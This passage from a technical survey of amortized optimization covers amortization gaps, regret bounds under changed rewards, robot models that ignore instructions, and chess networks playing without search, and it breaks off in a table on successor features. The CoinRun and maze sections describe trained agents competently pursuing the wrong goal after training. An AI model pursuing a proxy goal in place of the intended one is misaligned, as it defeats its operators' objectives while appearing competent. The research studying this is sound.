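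A uniform generator can produce four tight clusters, but given the cluster centers, each city is typically about four times as likely to land where it does under Bae's clustered generator as under the uniform one. Over 100 cities, these factors multiply to far more than 10⁴⁰, and a C that large makes the bound too loose to be informative.

Other shifts widen the gap much less. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) trained networks only on uniform maps of 100 cities and tested them on "explosion" maps, where cities are pushed away from a point, and "implosion" maps, where they are drawn towards one. The gaps were comparable to those on uniform maps. They widened on maps with more cities, but the largest network still had a gap of only 0.576% on uniform maps of 1,000 cities.

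How instances differ from the training data seems to matter more than whether they are new. *Model of Models* (2026) tested an amortized network that reads examples of a task and outputs a small specialist model for it. The network extrapolated well to sine waves with unfamiliar heights, while MAML, a method that adapts to each task by gradient steps, diverged. Both failed on unfamiliar frequencies, but MAML was about twice as robust, and the network gave its wrong answers with high confidence.

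*Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026) found a similar pattern for a network that infers the rules behind a fractal from its image. The network's first guess got worse under every shift. When only the fractal's location was unfamiliar, refining that guess still beat starting from random points on 208 of 256 fractals, even though the random starts had twice the computing time. When the geometry was unfamiliar, random starts with the extra time did better.

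### How large the network should be

A network that is too small can't represent the map from instances to solutions, so it has a gap even on familiar instances. A larger network can reduce that gap but increase the gap on new instances. When Shu and colleagues enlarged the encoder of a digit model, the total gap on held-out images rose from 8.54 to 11.32 nats, and the log-probability the decoder assigned to those images fell by 0.5 nats. Cremer and colleagues had already seen the gap grow, but not the log-probability fall.

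Shu and colleagues' remedy, adding noise to the encoder's inputs, illustrates the two pressures. They proved that if the permitted form includes the exact posteriors, an encoder of unlimited capacity trained with noise would output a weighted average of the right answers for the training images, with more weight on images more similar to the input. As the noise increases, the weights fall off more slowly with distance. An encoder trained with almost no noise memorizes its training images, while too much noise makes it give every image the same answer.

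In other cases, larger networks did better on unfamiliar instances. In *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers*, going from the smallest network to the largest reduced the gap on 1,000-city maps from 2.172% to 0.576%. When Hülskamp and colleagues increased network size from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters, the share of real test cases on which two networks chose different labels fell from 7.5% to 5.9%. The supply of training instances may explain the difference. Shu and colleagues chose small image datasets, which a large encoder can memorize, whereas a program can generate as many maps or synthetic tables as are needed for training.

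Adding capacity to a network doesn't make up for kinds of instances missing from its training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, networks that try to recover the few hidden factors behind each data point. In a toy problem, adding a layer of 256 units to the encoder made its answers nearly perfect on familiar combinations of factors. Its answers on a new combination were completely wrong, because it assigned every point to the factors that were active in training. In related tests, methods that solved for each data point separately became nearly perfect once they had enough measurements, while the autoencoders leveled off well below that.

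## What changing the objective does to a learned map

After the objective changes, a network's answer may be wrong even for an input just like those it was trained on. The bounds on unfamiliar instances don't cover this case.

### Three arrangements

A system can hold the objective in its weights, take it as an input or consult it at run time, and a small problem shows how these three arrangements differ:

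f(y; x, w) = (y − x)² + w·y²

In the objective (y − x)² + wy², the first term pulls the answer y towards x, the second pulls it towards zero, and the weight w sets how much the second term counts. Setting the slope, 2(y − x) + 2wy, to zero gives the optimum y∗ = x/(1 + w). For any other answer, the objective is (1 + w)(y − y∗)² above its minimum. Changing w changes the objective but not the instance x.

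Let x = 2, and suppose w moves from 1 to 3. The best answer falls from 1 to 0.5.

A map trained only at w = 1 has learned ŷ = x/2, so it still outputs 1, with an excess cost of 1. Its amortization gap at w = 1 was zero, so the whole excess comes from the change of objective.

Suppose instead that the map receives w and has learned the straight line ŷ = x(1 − w/2), which is exact at the training weights w = 0 and w = 1. At w = 3 it outputs −1, an excess of 9, which is much worse than if it had ignored w. At w = 0.5, between the training weights, the line does better than the fixed map, with an excess of 0.04 against 0.17.

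The run-time arrangement can start from either answer and improve it. At w = 3 the slope is 8y − 4, and one gradient step of size 0.1 gives these results:

| Starting answer | Excess cost | Answer after one step | Excess cost after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (objective fixed at w = 1) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| −1 (w as an input) | 9 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 (no training at all) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The step removes 96% of the excess wherever it starts. An untrained guess of 0 does exactly as well as the map trained at w = 1, so in this case the old training doesn't help with the new problem.

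Access to the new objective isn't quite enough, though, because a step size that suited the old objective can be badly wrong for the new one. At w = 19, the objective is so steep that the same step size overshoots, moving the answer from 1 to −2.6 and raising the excess from 16.2 to 145.8.

Scientific inference uses all three arrangements. A network that infers a simulator's parameters θ from data x is trained with a particular prior. That prior helps determine which answer is right, so changing it changes the objective. Yang, Rissanen and colleagues (2025), in *PriorGuide*, note that most such networks need retraining for a new prior. A few take the prior as an input, for instance as a histogram, and handle the kinds of prior that their training covered. PriorGuide applies the new prior at run time, using the fact that the posterior under a new prior q is proportional to the old posterior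 multiplied by q(θ)/p_train(θ), where p_train is the training prior. For example, if the training prior gave two hypotheses equal weight and the network's posterior is 80% to 20%, a new prior of 10% to 90% gives a corrected posterior of about 31% to 69%.

Yang and colleagues' network is a diffusion model, which produces samples by removing noise in many small steps. They approximate this correction by making an extra adjustment to the sample at each step. More computation makes the result more accurate. The method breaks down where the training prior was close to zero, because the network learned little about those parameter values.

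This correction is possible because the old posterior keeps a relative probability for every value of θ, and these can be reweighted. A policy that outputs only its best action can't be corrected this way because it doesn't record how the rejected actions would have scored.

### How much a policy can lose

For policies, a short argument limits the damage. Suppose a policy π was trained for reward r, and a new reward r′ replaces it. Let J(π) be the policy's average discounted return under r, and J′(π) its return under r′. Let ε be the largest difference between the two rewards, max|r − r′|. At each step the rewards differ by at most ε, so for any policy at all the two returns differ by at most

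ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ)

Now let π′ be the best policy for r′. The regret of π under r′ is J′(π′) − J′(π), which splits into three parts:

[J′(π′) − J(π′)] + [J(π′) − J(π)] + [J(π) − J′(π)]

The outer brackets each compare one policy's returns under the two rewards, so each is at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle bracket is at most the regret of π under r, because π′ can't do better under r than the best policy for r does. Therefore

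regret under r′ ≤ regret under r + 2·max|r − r′|/(1 − γ)

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) derives the ε/(1 − γ) step from the Bellman equation instead. If Δ is the largest difference between the two value functions, then Δ ≤ ε + γΔ. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) applies the full inequality to a network that takes an estimated code for the reward as input. There, ε is the difference between the intended reward and the reward the code describes.

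Of the two terms, only the regret under r depends on how well the network amortizes. A larger network or more training can reduce this regret, and unfamiliar instances can increase it.

The extreme case is r′ = −r. Every return changes sign, so a perfect amortizer for r is the worst possible policy for r′. Any policy's regret under r and its regret under −r add up to the difference between the best and worst achievable returns under r. A network trained poorly on r therefore does better under −r than one trained well, by exactly the amount it does worse under r.

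For less extreme changes, the bound is often too loose to be useful. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 100. A reward difference of 0.01 gives a second term of 2, but a difference of 0.5 gives 100, so the bound rules nothing out. Adding 0.5 to every reward also gives 100, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* also proves a sharper bound, which it calls classical, for a policy that is optimal under the old reward. The regret is at most the sum, over all states and actions, of r′ − r multiplied by how much more often the new optimal policy visits them than the old one. Later visits count less, as set by γ. A constant added to every reward cancels out, since both policies make the same total number of discounted visits. The bound therefore depends only on reward differences at states and actions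 that the two policies visit at different rates. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) similarly replaces the maximum with a distance that ignores such harmless changes and averages over a chosen set of transitions, then adds a penalty for policies that stray from that set.

### Competent pursuit and loss of competence

Two policies can have the same regret for very different reasons. One may still be competently pursuing the old objective, giving answers that are good by the standard it was trained on, while the other may have lost competence and give answers that aren't good by any relevant standard.

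Both cases appear in the quadratic example. The answer 1 at w = 3 is competent pursuit of the old objective, since 1 is the exact optimum for w = 1. The map that gives −1 has lost its competence, because with x = 2 the optimum for any weight of zero or more lies between 0 and 2.

When the objective changes, a map with the old objective fixed in its weights should keep producing good solutions to the old one, as long as the instances resemble those in training. A map that takes the objective as an input should do well on objectives close to those in its training and worse on those further away. However, if training never made that input necessary, the network may not use it and may keep optimizing for the old objective. A system that evaluates the objective at run time should neither optimize for the old objective nor get worse on unfamiliar ones, provided that its search is strong enough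 and that it evaluates the new objective rather than a learned approximation of the old one.

Real changes can involve both failures, because pursuing a new objective tends to produce new situations. The chess variant Horde, for example, changes both the starting position and what counts as a win.

### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known demonstration of agents competently pursuing the wrong objective. CoinRun is a video game with automatically generated levels. The player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the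 end.

This is strictly an instance shift, since the coin earned the reward throughout. But the training levels fit two objectives equally well, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". Both give the same rewards on those levels, so any policy has the same regret under either, and measuring the amortization gap there could not have revealed which objective the agent would pursue. On the test levels, the two objectives differed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this condition goal-environment ambiguity and defines goal misgeneralization as a possible result, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal on new instances.

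"Reach the right-hand end" is only an approximate description. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The critic, the value network that had guided the agent's training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and its output hardly changed when the coin was visible. So the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. A search that used this critic in new levels would have stopped at the wall.

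Langosco and colleagues separate the two failures formally by estimating the probability that a path through a small grid came from an agent heading for a goal rather than one following an arbitrary rule. That probability was above 0.999 for a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a single route and got stuck when its starting point moved. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the method, which needs a list of possible goals, quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

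Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that the share of varied levels needed differs between games. In one game, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. Standard training kept producing mice that went to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

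They also proved that rare exceptions can fail to correct the problem. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict on a share α of training levels. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. Training that stops within α of the optimum may therefore stop at that policy. The frequency bound applies here again. If α is 0.001 and every level in use has a conflict, those levels have become 1,000 times as common, and an average loss of 0.001 can become a loss of 1. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible. Which policy training finds depends on what the network learns most easily.

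Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to keep training on the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In the corner game, every version they tried worked when 1% of levels contained conflicts. The most flexible version, which used an exact solver to find the best score on each level, worked in every game at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000. But when it had to estimate the best score from the agent's own past attempts, it did worse than standard training in a more complex game with keys and chests. Measuring the gap can thus help correct the objective a network learns, if the reference solver is good and the level generator produces some conflicts.

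Retraining a planner whose objective is fixed in its weights may not remove the old objective. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one shape and color in a maze, then retrained copies of them on a different object. They tested 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, including combinations that never occurred in training. Features of the first object still attracted the agents after retraining, even when the second object didn't share them. The agents' choices were also coherent, in that giving each object a single score per agent predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

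Predicting the objective from the training data alone is harder. Brown and Young's agents generally responded more to shape than to color. But color mattered more in a maze test by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line went to a yellow gem instead of a red line 89% of the time.

### When the input has no effect

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and output robot arm movements. Because the objective is one of their inputs, one might expect them to avoid this failure.

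In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to ask for a different object in it, such as the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot arm tended to carry out the original task. One model that had succeeded in about 97% of standard tests did nearly as well on one set of tasks when the instruction was blank.

The training data are a likely reason. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version that received them. If the scene nearly always reveals the task, reading the instruction barely lowers the training loss. The ambiguity is the same as in CoinRun, where the right-hand wall played the role of the scene.

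But not every model ignores the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by requesting a new object in a familiar scene. Three went to the place where the scene's original task had always sent them, which is competent pursuit of the old objective. The other three, all from the π family, usually went to where the requested object had been in training, although it was now somewhere else. This behavior doesn't fit neatly under either failure, because the instruction changed what the arm did but selected a stored destination rather than a new solution.

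Zhang and colleagues then traced the cause inside the newest of these, π0.5, by moving the requested object and blocking connections in the network. With nothing blocked, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. This fell to 0 when they stopped the image-processing part from reading the instruction, and rose to 64 when they instead stopped the action-producing part from reading it directly. So the network could locate the object and used that information, but a more direct connection from words to movements often overrode it. In the original scenes, blocking the direct connection made almost no difference (the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 trials), so ordinary tests would not have exposed the conflict.

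In a larger test, strengthening the influence of the image route and removing that of the direct route, without retraining, raised task success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, though most trials still failed. The network therefore already had some of the competence it seemed to lack.

### When the search is too weak

Consulting the objective at run time prevents these failures only if the search can find good solutions. In *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control*, Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) gave planners an exact simulator and the true reward function, which real systems often lack. The planners had to move a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joints into a series of target poses. A near-optimal score was about 730. Planning from random proposals scored 10 or 11, and random actions without planning scored 9.

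A simpler four-legged robot scored 400 out of about 650 on its version of the pose task, so the planner itself worked. But with 20 joints, there are too many possible movements for a limited search to find a good one by chance, so competence is lost even though the objective is exactly right. Byravan and colleagues found that planning succeeded on the hard tasks only when a trained policy proposed plausible actions. Such a policy is itself amortized, so if it learned its proposals under an old objective, the search may never try the actions that the new one requires. Whether more lookahead can make up for this depends on how much the two objectives differ.

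The other condition is that the search evaluates the right objective. Many planners score outcomes with a learned reward or value network, whose weights are fixed like any other network's. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* points out that if the reward model is biased, improving the planner's model of the world can lead to worse outcomes, because the planner then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

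## Chess networks that play without search

A chess network that chooses its moves without search has its objective fixed in its weights. Its training data came from players or engines trying to win standard chess, and its input is usually just a position, with no description of what counts as winning. Chess is convenient for studying such networks because researchers can compare them with very strong search engines and test them on variants that change the starting position or the goal while the pieces move almost as usual.

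### Learning Stockfish's evaluations

Stockfish, generally considered the strongest chess engine, searches through possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches with a small, fast neural network. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish as the slow solver and trained a network to predict its answers. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess, removed duplicate positions, and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each of the remaining positions, about 530 million in all. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken 8,864 days, or about 24 years, without parallel computing.

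Each evaluation is Stockfish's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of the chance of winning after a given move. Ruoss and colleagues divided this range into 128 equal bins and trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the right bin from the position s and the move a. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move, computes the expected win percentage

Q̂(s, a) = Σ z · P(z | s, a)

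where z runs over the bins' win percentages, and plays the move with the highest result.

The network amortizes Stockfish's value estimates, and the program plays the move with the best estimate. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, count this as a search one move deep. A fully amortized player would predict Stockfish's top move directly, which is behavioral cloning. Ruoss and colleagues compared the two methods using smaller networks and 40 million training examples for each method, and the cloned player was about 250 Elo points weaker. Their main explanation is that a best move contains less information than a set of evaluations.

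Memorization can't account for much of the large network's strength. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, getting every move of the solution right, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training.

### The gap in playing strength

Ruoss and colleagues played their network against other engines in a tournament with 400 games per pair. The tournament included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Both engines learned from self-play and normally use their networks inside Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of continuations by exploring promising moves more often. Ruoss and colleagues also ran both networks without search.

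Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect a score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, where a draw counts as half. The last column below applies this formula:

| Player without search | Elo | Reference with search | Elo | Gap | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | 2299 | Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 412 | 9% |
| Leela, policy network | 2292 | Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 566 | 4% |
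| Leela, value network | 2418 | Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 440 | 7% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | 1777 | AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 693 | 2% |
| AlphaZero, value network | 1992 | AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 478 | 6% |

The margins of error on the ratings are 15 to 25 points, so these gaps are far too large to be noise.

In exchange, the transformer takes 57 milliseconds per move, compared with about 1,525 for Stockfish. By the break-even formula, and ignoring differences in hardware, the transformer would have to play about 520 million moves to save as much time as the labeling alone took. Playing without search doesn't always save time, however. Leela's value network took about as long per move as Leela's full search (117 and 116 milliseconds), because the program evaluated the legal moves one at a time.

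Ruoss and colleagues warn that comparing all these engines "comes with a lot of caveats". The engines differ in their training, their inputs, and whether they search. The other engines receive the whole game history, while the transformer receives little more than the current position. It therefore can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw, so the program needs a hand-written rule to avoid some of these draws. The Leela and AlphaZero rows avoid most of these problems because they compare a network with a search that uses the same network.

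Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per legal move isn't the optimum either. It has to spend as long on hopeless moves as on good ones. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish roughly the same total time (1.5 seconds per position) and let it divide the time itself, its rating was 2935, which widens its lead over the transformer to 636 points.

The transformer also had Stockfish's help in finishing won games. The training data gave every forced checkmate Stockfish found the same evaluation, 100%, so the network did not learn to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five. It sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them scored above 99%. The problem comes from the training objective rather than from amortization error, since a network that predicted every evaluation perfectly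 would still have it.

Ratings also depend heavily on the opponents. The same transformer reached 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, that bots punish its tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. The 2895 rating is the basis for calling the network "grandmaster-level". Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid that label because nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. Engine lists use a different scale from Lichess, so their ratings cannot be compared directly with the 2299. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites engine-list ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026.

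### Positions with a known answer

Forced checkmates give a cleaner measurement, because the right answer doesn't depend on how long the reference engine searched. Miłosz and colleagues tested a Leela policy network on thousands of them, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the mate. The network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. Having more moves to get right explains very little of this decline. If the network had been as accurate on every move as it was on mates in one, it would have solved about 99.7% of the mates in five.

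Leela's policy network learns to match how often a search visits each move, which isn't quite the same as finding the best move, so its mistakes could come from the training target. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) checked this on 8,648 puzzles where the right move was the top choice at some intermediate layer of a Leela network but not in its final output. On these puzzles, the search that generates the training targets gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network therefore failed to reproduce a correct target, which is an amortization error in the strict sense. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's own value output also rated the right move above the one it played. Sandmann and colleagues selected the puzzles for this failure, so the percentages don't show how common it is in ordinary games.

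### Later networks

Networks that play without search have narrowed the gap to a fixed reference since 2024. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a 191-million-parameter transformer on games from Leela's self-play, with an attention mechanism designed around how chess pieces move. On a scale that fixes the Ruoss transformer at 2299, it scored 2374 when playing its policy's top move and 2466 when choosing by value. The policy version needed about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. But the same network also made the full Leela engine, which uses search, more than 100 points stronger, so the gap between playing with and without search may not have shrunk.

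Ye and colleagues trained a network to predict several future moves and positions along with its next move, refining the whole prediction over 20 steps. The network had 7 million parameters, was trained on 100,000 games, and reached an Elo rating of 1995 in their tournament. A network of the same size that predicted just the next move reached 1467, and the Stockfish version that labeled the data reached 2689.

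Another weakness of imitating search is that the training games come from play with search, while a player without search makes different mistakes and reaches different positions. To try to remove this mismatch, Miłosz and colleagues continued training the Chessformer network for about 2,000 steps on games it played against itself without search. The best of their many versions gained 17 points (±8). Longer training might help more, but the mismatch doesn't seem to be the main cause of a gap of several hundred points.

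Training a copy of the network on puzzles alone raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its playing strength by 258 points. Solving puzzles and winning games are different objectives, even though the rules are the same and good players do well at both. Puzzle accuracy is therefore a risky substitute for playing strength when measuring the amortization gap.

### Unfamiliar positions

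Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, retrained a network of the Ruoss design and tested it on unfamiliar positions and on two chess variants. The network has about 270 million parameters and is fully amortized, predicting Stockfish's best move in one pass. It has no filter to stop it from choosing an illegal move. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can only arise after a pawn promotes, such as those where White has three queens or one side has two bishops on squares of the same color.

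They then checked whether the network's moves were legal and how often they agreed with a deeper Stockfish search:

| Positions | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
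| Game positions with same-colored bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Boards full of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network learned the rules well enough to apply them to unfamiliar puzzles. It made only four illegal moves on these puzzles, all with pinned pieces, which may not move because that would expose the king. A pinned piece appeared in 342 puzzles, so the network usually handled pins correctly too.

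The quality of the network's moves is harder to judge from this table, because a move that differs from Stockfish's can be just as good. Puzzles avoid this problem, since any move but the solution makes the position much worse. The network found the complete solution to nearly as many puzzles on unfamiliar boards (54.7%) as on familiar ones (58.8%). A side with three queens probably has many winning moves, so the 30.5% agreement with Stockfish may exaggerate how much the network's play suffers in those positions.

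A place in the top ten also means little for the starting positions, where at most 20 moves are legal and about 12 are plausible. The choice of moves is more informative. In 72% of the 959 Chess960 positions, the network advanced White's c-pawn or d-pawn two squares, both common first moves in standard chess. Stockfish did so in only 28%.

The knights-and-rooks boards were the most extreme. Each has two kings, 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights, with White to move. Nine in ten of the network's moves were still legal, but they probably matched Stockfish's not much more often than random legal moves would, given how many moves such boards allow. White's advantage is so large that many of the mismatched moves may win anyway. Mészáros and colleagues interpret the result as a failure to adapt, which is plausible, but their measure doesn't show how much worse the network's moves were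 than Stockfish's.

### Chess960: new positions, same objective

Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game and keeps the goal of checkmate. It is therefore an instance shift. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments between their network and five versions of Stockfish, weakened to skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20. In Horde, which has different rules for winning, they replaced Stockfish with Fairy-Stockfish, an engine built for variants. Every player had 500 games in each variant:

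| Variant | Network's place among six | Relative Elo | Score | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | +88 | 61% | 99.92% |
| Chess960 | 5th | −110 | 36% | 99.36% |
| Horde | 6th | −350 | 15% | 95.96% |

Relative Elo averages zero within each tournament, so the difference between the network's ratings in two tournaments doesn't measure a loss of strength. Its rating gap to the same opponent in each tournament is more useful. The network was 115 points above Stockfish level 2 in standard chess and 124 points below it in Chess960. Full-strength Stockfish had already played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game, so the network's difficulty lasted well beyond the shuffled starting position.

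On Lichess the difference seemed to disappear, with the network rated 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also lose their memorized openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches as usual. But the two ratings come from games against different groups of players. In standard chess, the network's opponents had an average rating of 1572 and 14% were human. In Chess960, their average rating was 2041 and 57% were human.

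Other tests also show a wider gap in Chess960, but its size varies. The smallest network from Ruoss and colleagues, with 9 million parameters, had a Lichess rating of 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) describe the 270-million-parameter network as falling close to amateur level in Chess960. They also found that classifiers trained to detect chess concepts in the network's internal activity were less accurate on Chess960 positions. For example, accuracy for well-placed knights fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. But the classifiers were trained on standard positions, so they may themselves have failed to generalize.

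Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) reported a much milder effect in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. In their Chess960 tournament, the Ruoss network still finished above Stockfish at skill level 10. They compared it with a 2.7-billion-parameter network they had trained on both Chess960 and standard chess. The new network was level with the Ruoss network in standard chess (1367 to 1370) and 70 points ahead in Chess960, though some of that lead may be due to its size. Full-strength Stockfish's lead over the Ruoss network grew from 620 points in standard chess to 845 in Chess960, and its lead over the new one grew from 623 to 775, so training on the variant seems to have removed only part of the extra gap. Giving the new network 2,000 search simulations per move added 340 points in standard chess and 324 in Chess960.

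### Horde: new positions and a new objective

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins by checkmate, and Black wins by capturing every white piece. The network won 31 of its 250 games as White. The paper's text gives 76 wins in 250 games as Black, but its table of results implies 45. The total for both colors is 76 wins in 500 games, which matches the network's overall score of 15%.

Black won 877 of the tournament's 1,500 games, and all six players won more often as Black than as White. The ratio of Black wins to White wins was 1.45 for the network and 1.41 for the tournament as a whole. This general advantage for Black explains almost all of the network's better result with Black, which Mészáros and colleagues take as a sign that the network partly adapted to the new goal.

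Capturing pieces also helps under both objectives. A network still playing standard chess would take undefended pawns whenever it could, and in Horde this brings Black closer to winning. Black's wins are therefore what one would expect from a network that still pursued the old objective and, in those games, still played competently.

In this variant, 4% of the network's moves were illegal. If the errors were independent, it would attempt at least one illegal move in about 80% of games lasting 40 moves, compared with about 3% in standard chess. Illegal moves are bad under any objective, so they must come from the unfamiliar positions. The network's results as White show the same thing, because White's way of winning hasn't changed and the network still lost 219 of 250 games. This comparison isn't perfectly clean, though, since a side without a king no longer has to protect one.

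The network's input also gave no direct indication that the objective had changed. It describes the board, the side to move and a few details such as castling rights, but not the variant. A network trained on many variants could perhaps infer the rules from the 36 pawns, but this one had never been trained on such a board. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess network that accepts written requests about playing style, so giving a network instructions is possible in principle.

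Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde either, because its search aims for a checkmate, which is impossible against a side with no king. Fairy-Stockfish can play because its programmers supplied the new winning condition and a way to evaluate the positions. The Horde tournament compared engines built for the new objective with a network that had no information about it. The result shows the value of being able to supply the objective, but it isn't a fair test of search against amortization. A harder test for a search engine would be to replace only the winning condition and keep the old evaluation.

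A cleaner experiment on the network would keep the standard starting position and legal moves and change only who wins, for example by making the checkmated player the winner. The result is predictable without running the experiment, because the network would receive the same inputs as before and so choose the same moves. Since the reward is reversed, better training on standard chess would make it lose more reliably, and the bound on regret would give no guarantee under the new rule.

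## Policies that take the objective as an input

The chess network did badly at Horde partly because nothing in its input described the new way to win. One remedy is to train a policy on many objectives and include a description of the current one in its input. Each instance is then a pair (s, r) of a state and a reward function. A new reward in a familiar state makes a new pair, so a change of objective becomes an instance shift.

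The frequency bound then applies to pairs of states and rewards, but it doesn't cover kinds of reward that never occurred in training. Training on many rewards also pairs the same state with different rewards, so a network that ignores the reward, as some robot models ignored their instructions, scores poorly in training.

The aim of zero-shot reinforcement learning is to act well on a new reward without further training or planning. A reward function assigns a number to every state, which is usually too much information to give a network directly. Most methods therefore compress the reward into a short list of numbers, the task vector z.

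### Goal-conditioned value functions

The compression is easy if the agent is rewarded only for reaching a particular state, because the task vector can be that state, g. A network learns Q(s, a, g), the usual Q with the goal as an extra input, by training on many goals. At run time someone supplies g, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a, g). The taxi network also took the destination as an input, but its preference for short routes was fixed in the weights.

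Objectives such as "run as fast as possible" or "avoid the puddles on the way" can't be expressed as a goal. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) describes a more general method called functional reward encoding, in which a transformer compresses a sample of states and their rewards into z. The training rewards include goals, linear functions and the outputs of random neural networks. The value network still has to learn from examples how the best values depend on z.

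### Successor features

Part of the dependence on the objective doesn't have to be learned, because a fixed policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards at the states it visits. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) uses this to separate a policy's behavior from its value.

They describe each step by a list of features φ, and assume that the reward is φ·w, the sum of the features multiplied by weights w. One of their illustrations is a producer whose output is stable but whose prices vary. The features are the quantities of each good produced in a step, and w is the price list. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals it can expect:

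ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The weights don't change from step to step, so they come out of the sum, which gives

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

Before the reward is known, the agent learns ψ for each of several policies, using a Bellman equation with φ in place of the reward. When a new reward arrives, the agent uses linear regression to find the w for which φ·w best fits a sample of rewards. It then computes ψᵢ(s, a)·w for every stored policy i and every action a, and takes the action with the highest result. Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement. They proved that, if the successor features are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy.

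Suppose a producer makes two goods. It learned policy A when only the first good had a price, and policy B when both goods were worth 1 a unit. It never learned policy C, because C was not the best choice at either set of prices.

| Policy | Expected totals | Return at prices (1, 0) | Return at prices (1, 1) | Return at prices (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (stored) | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
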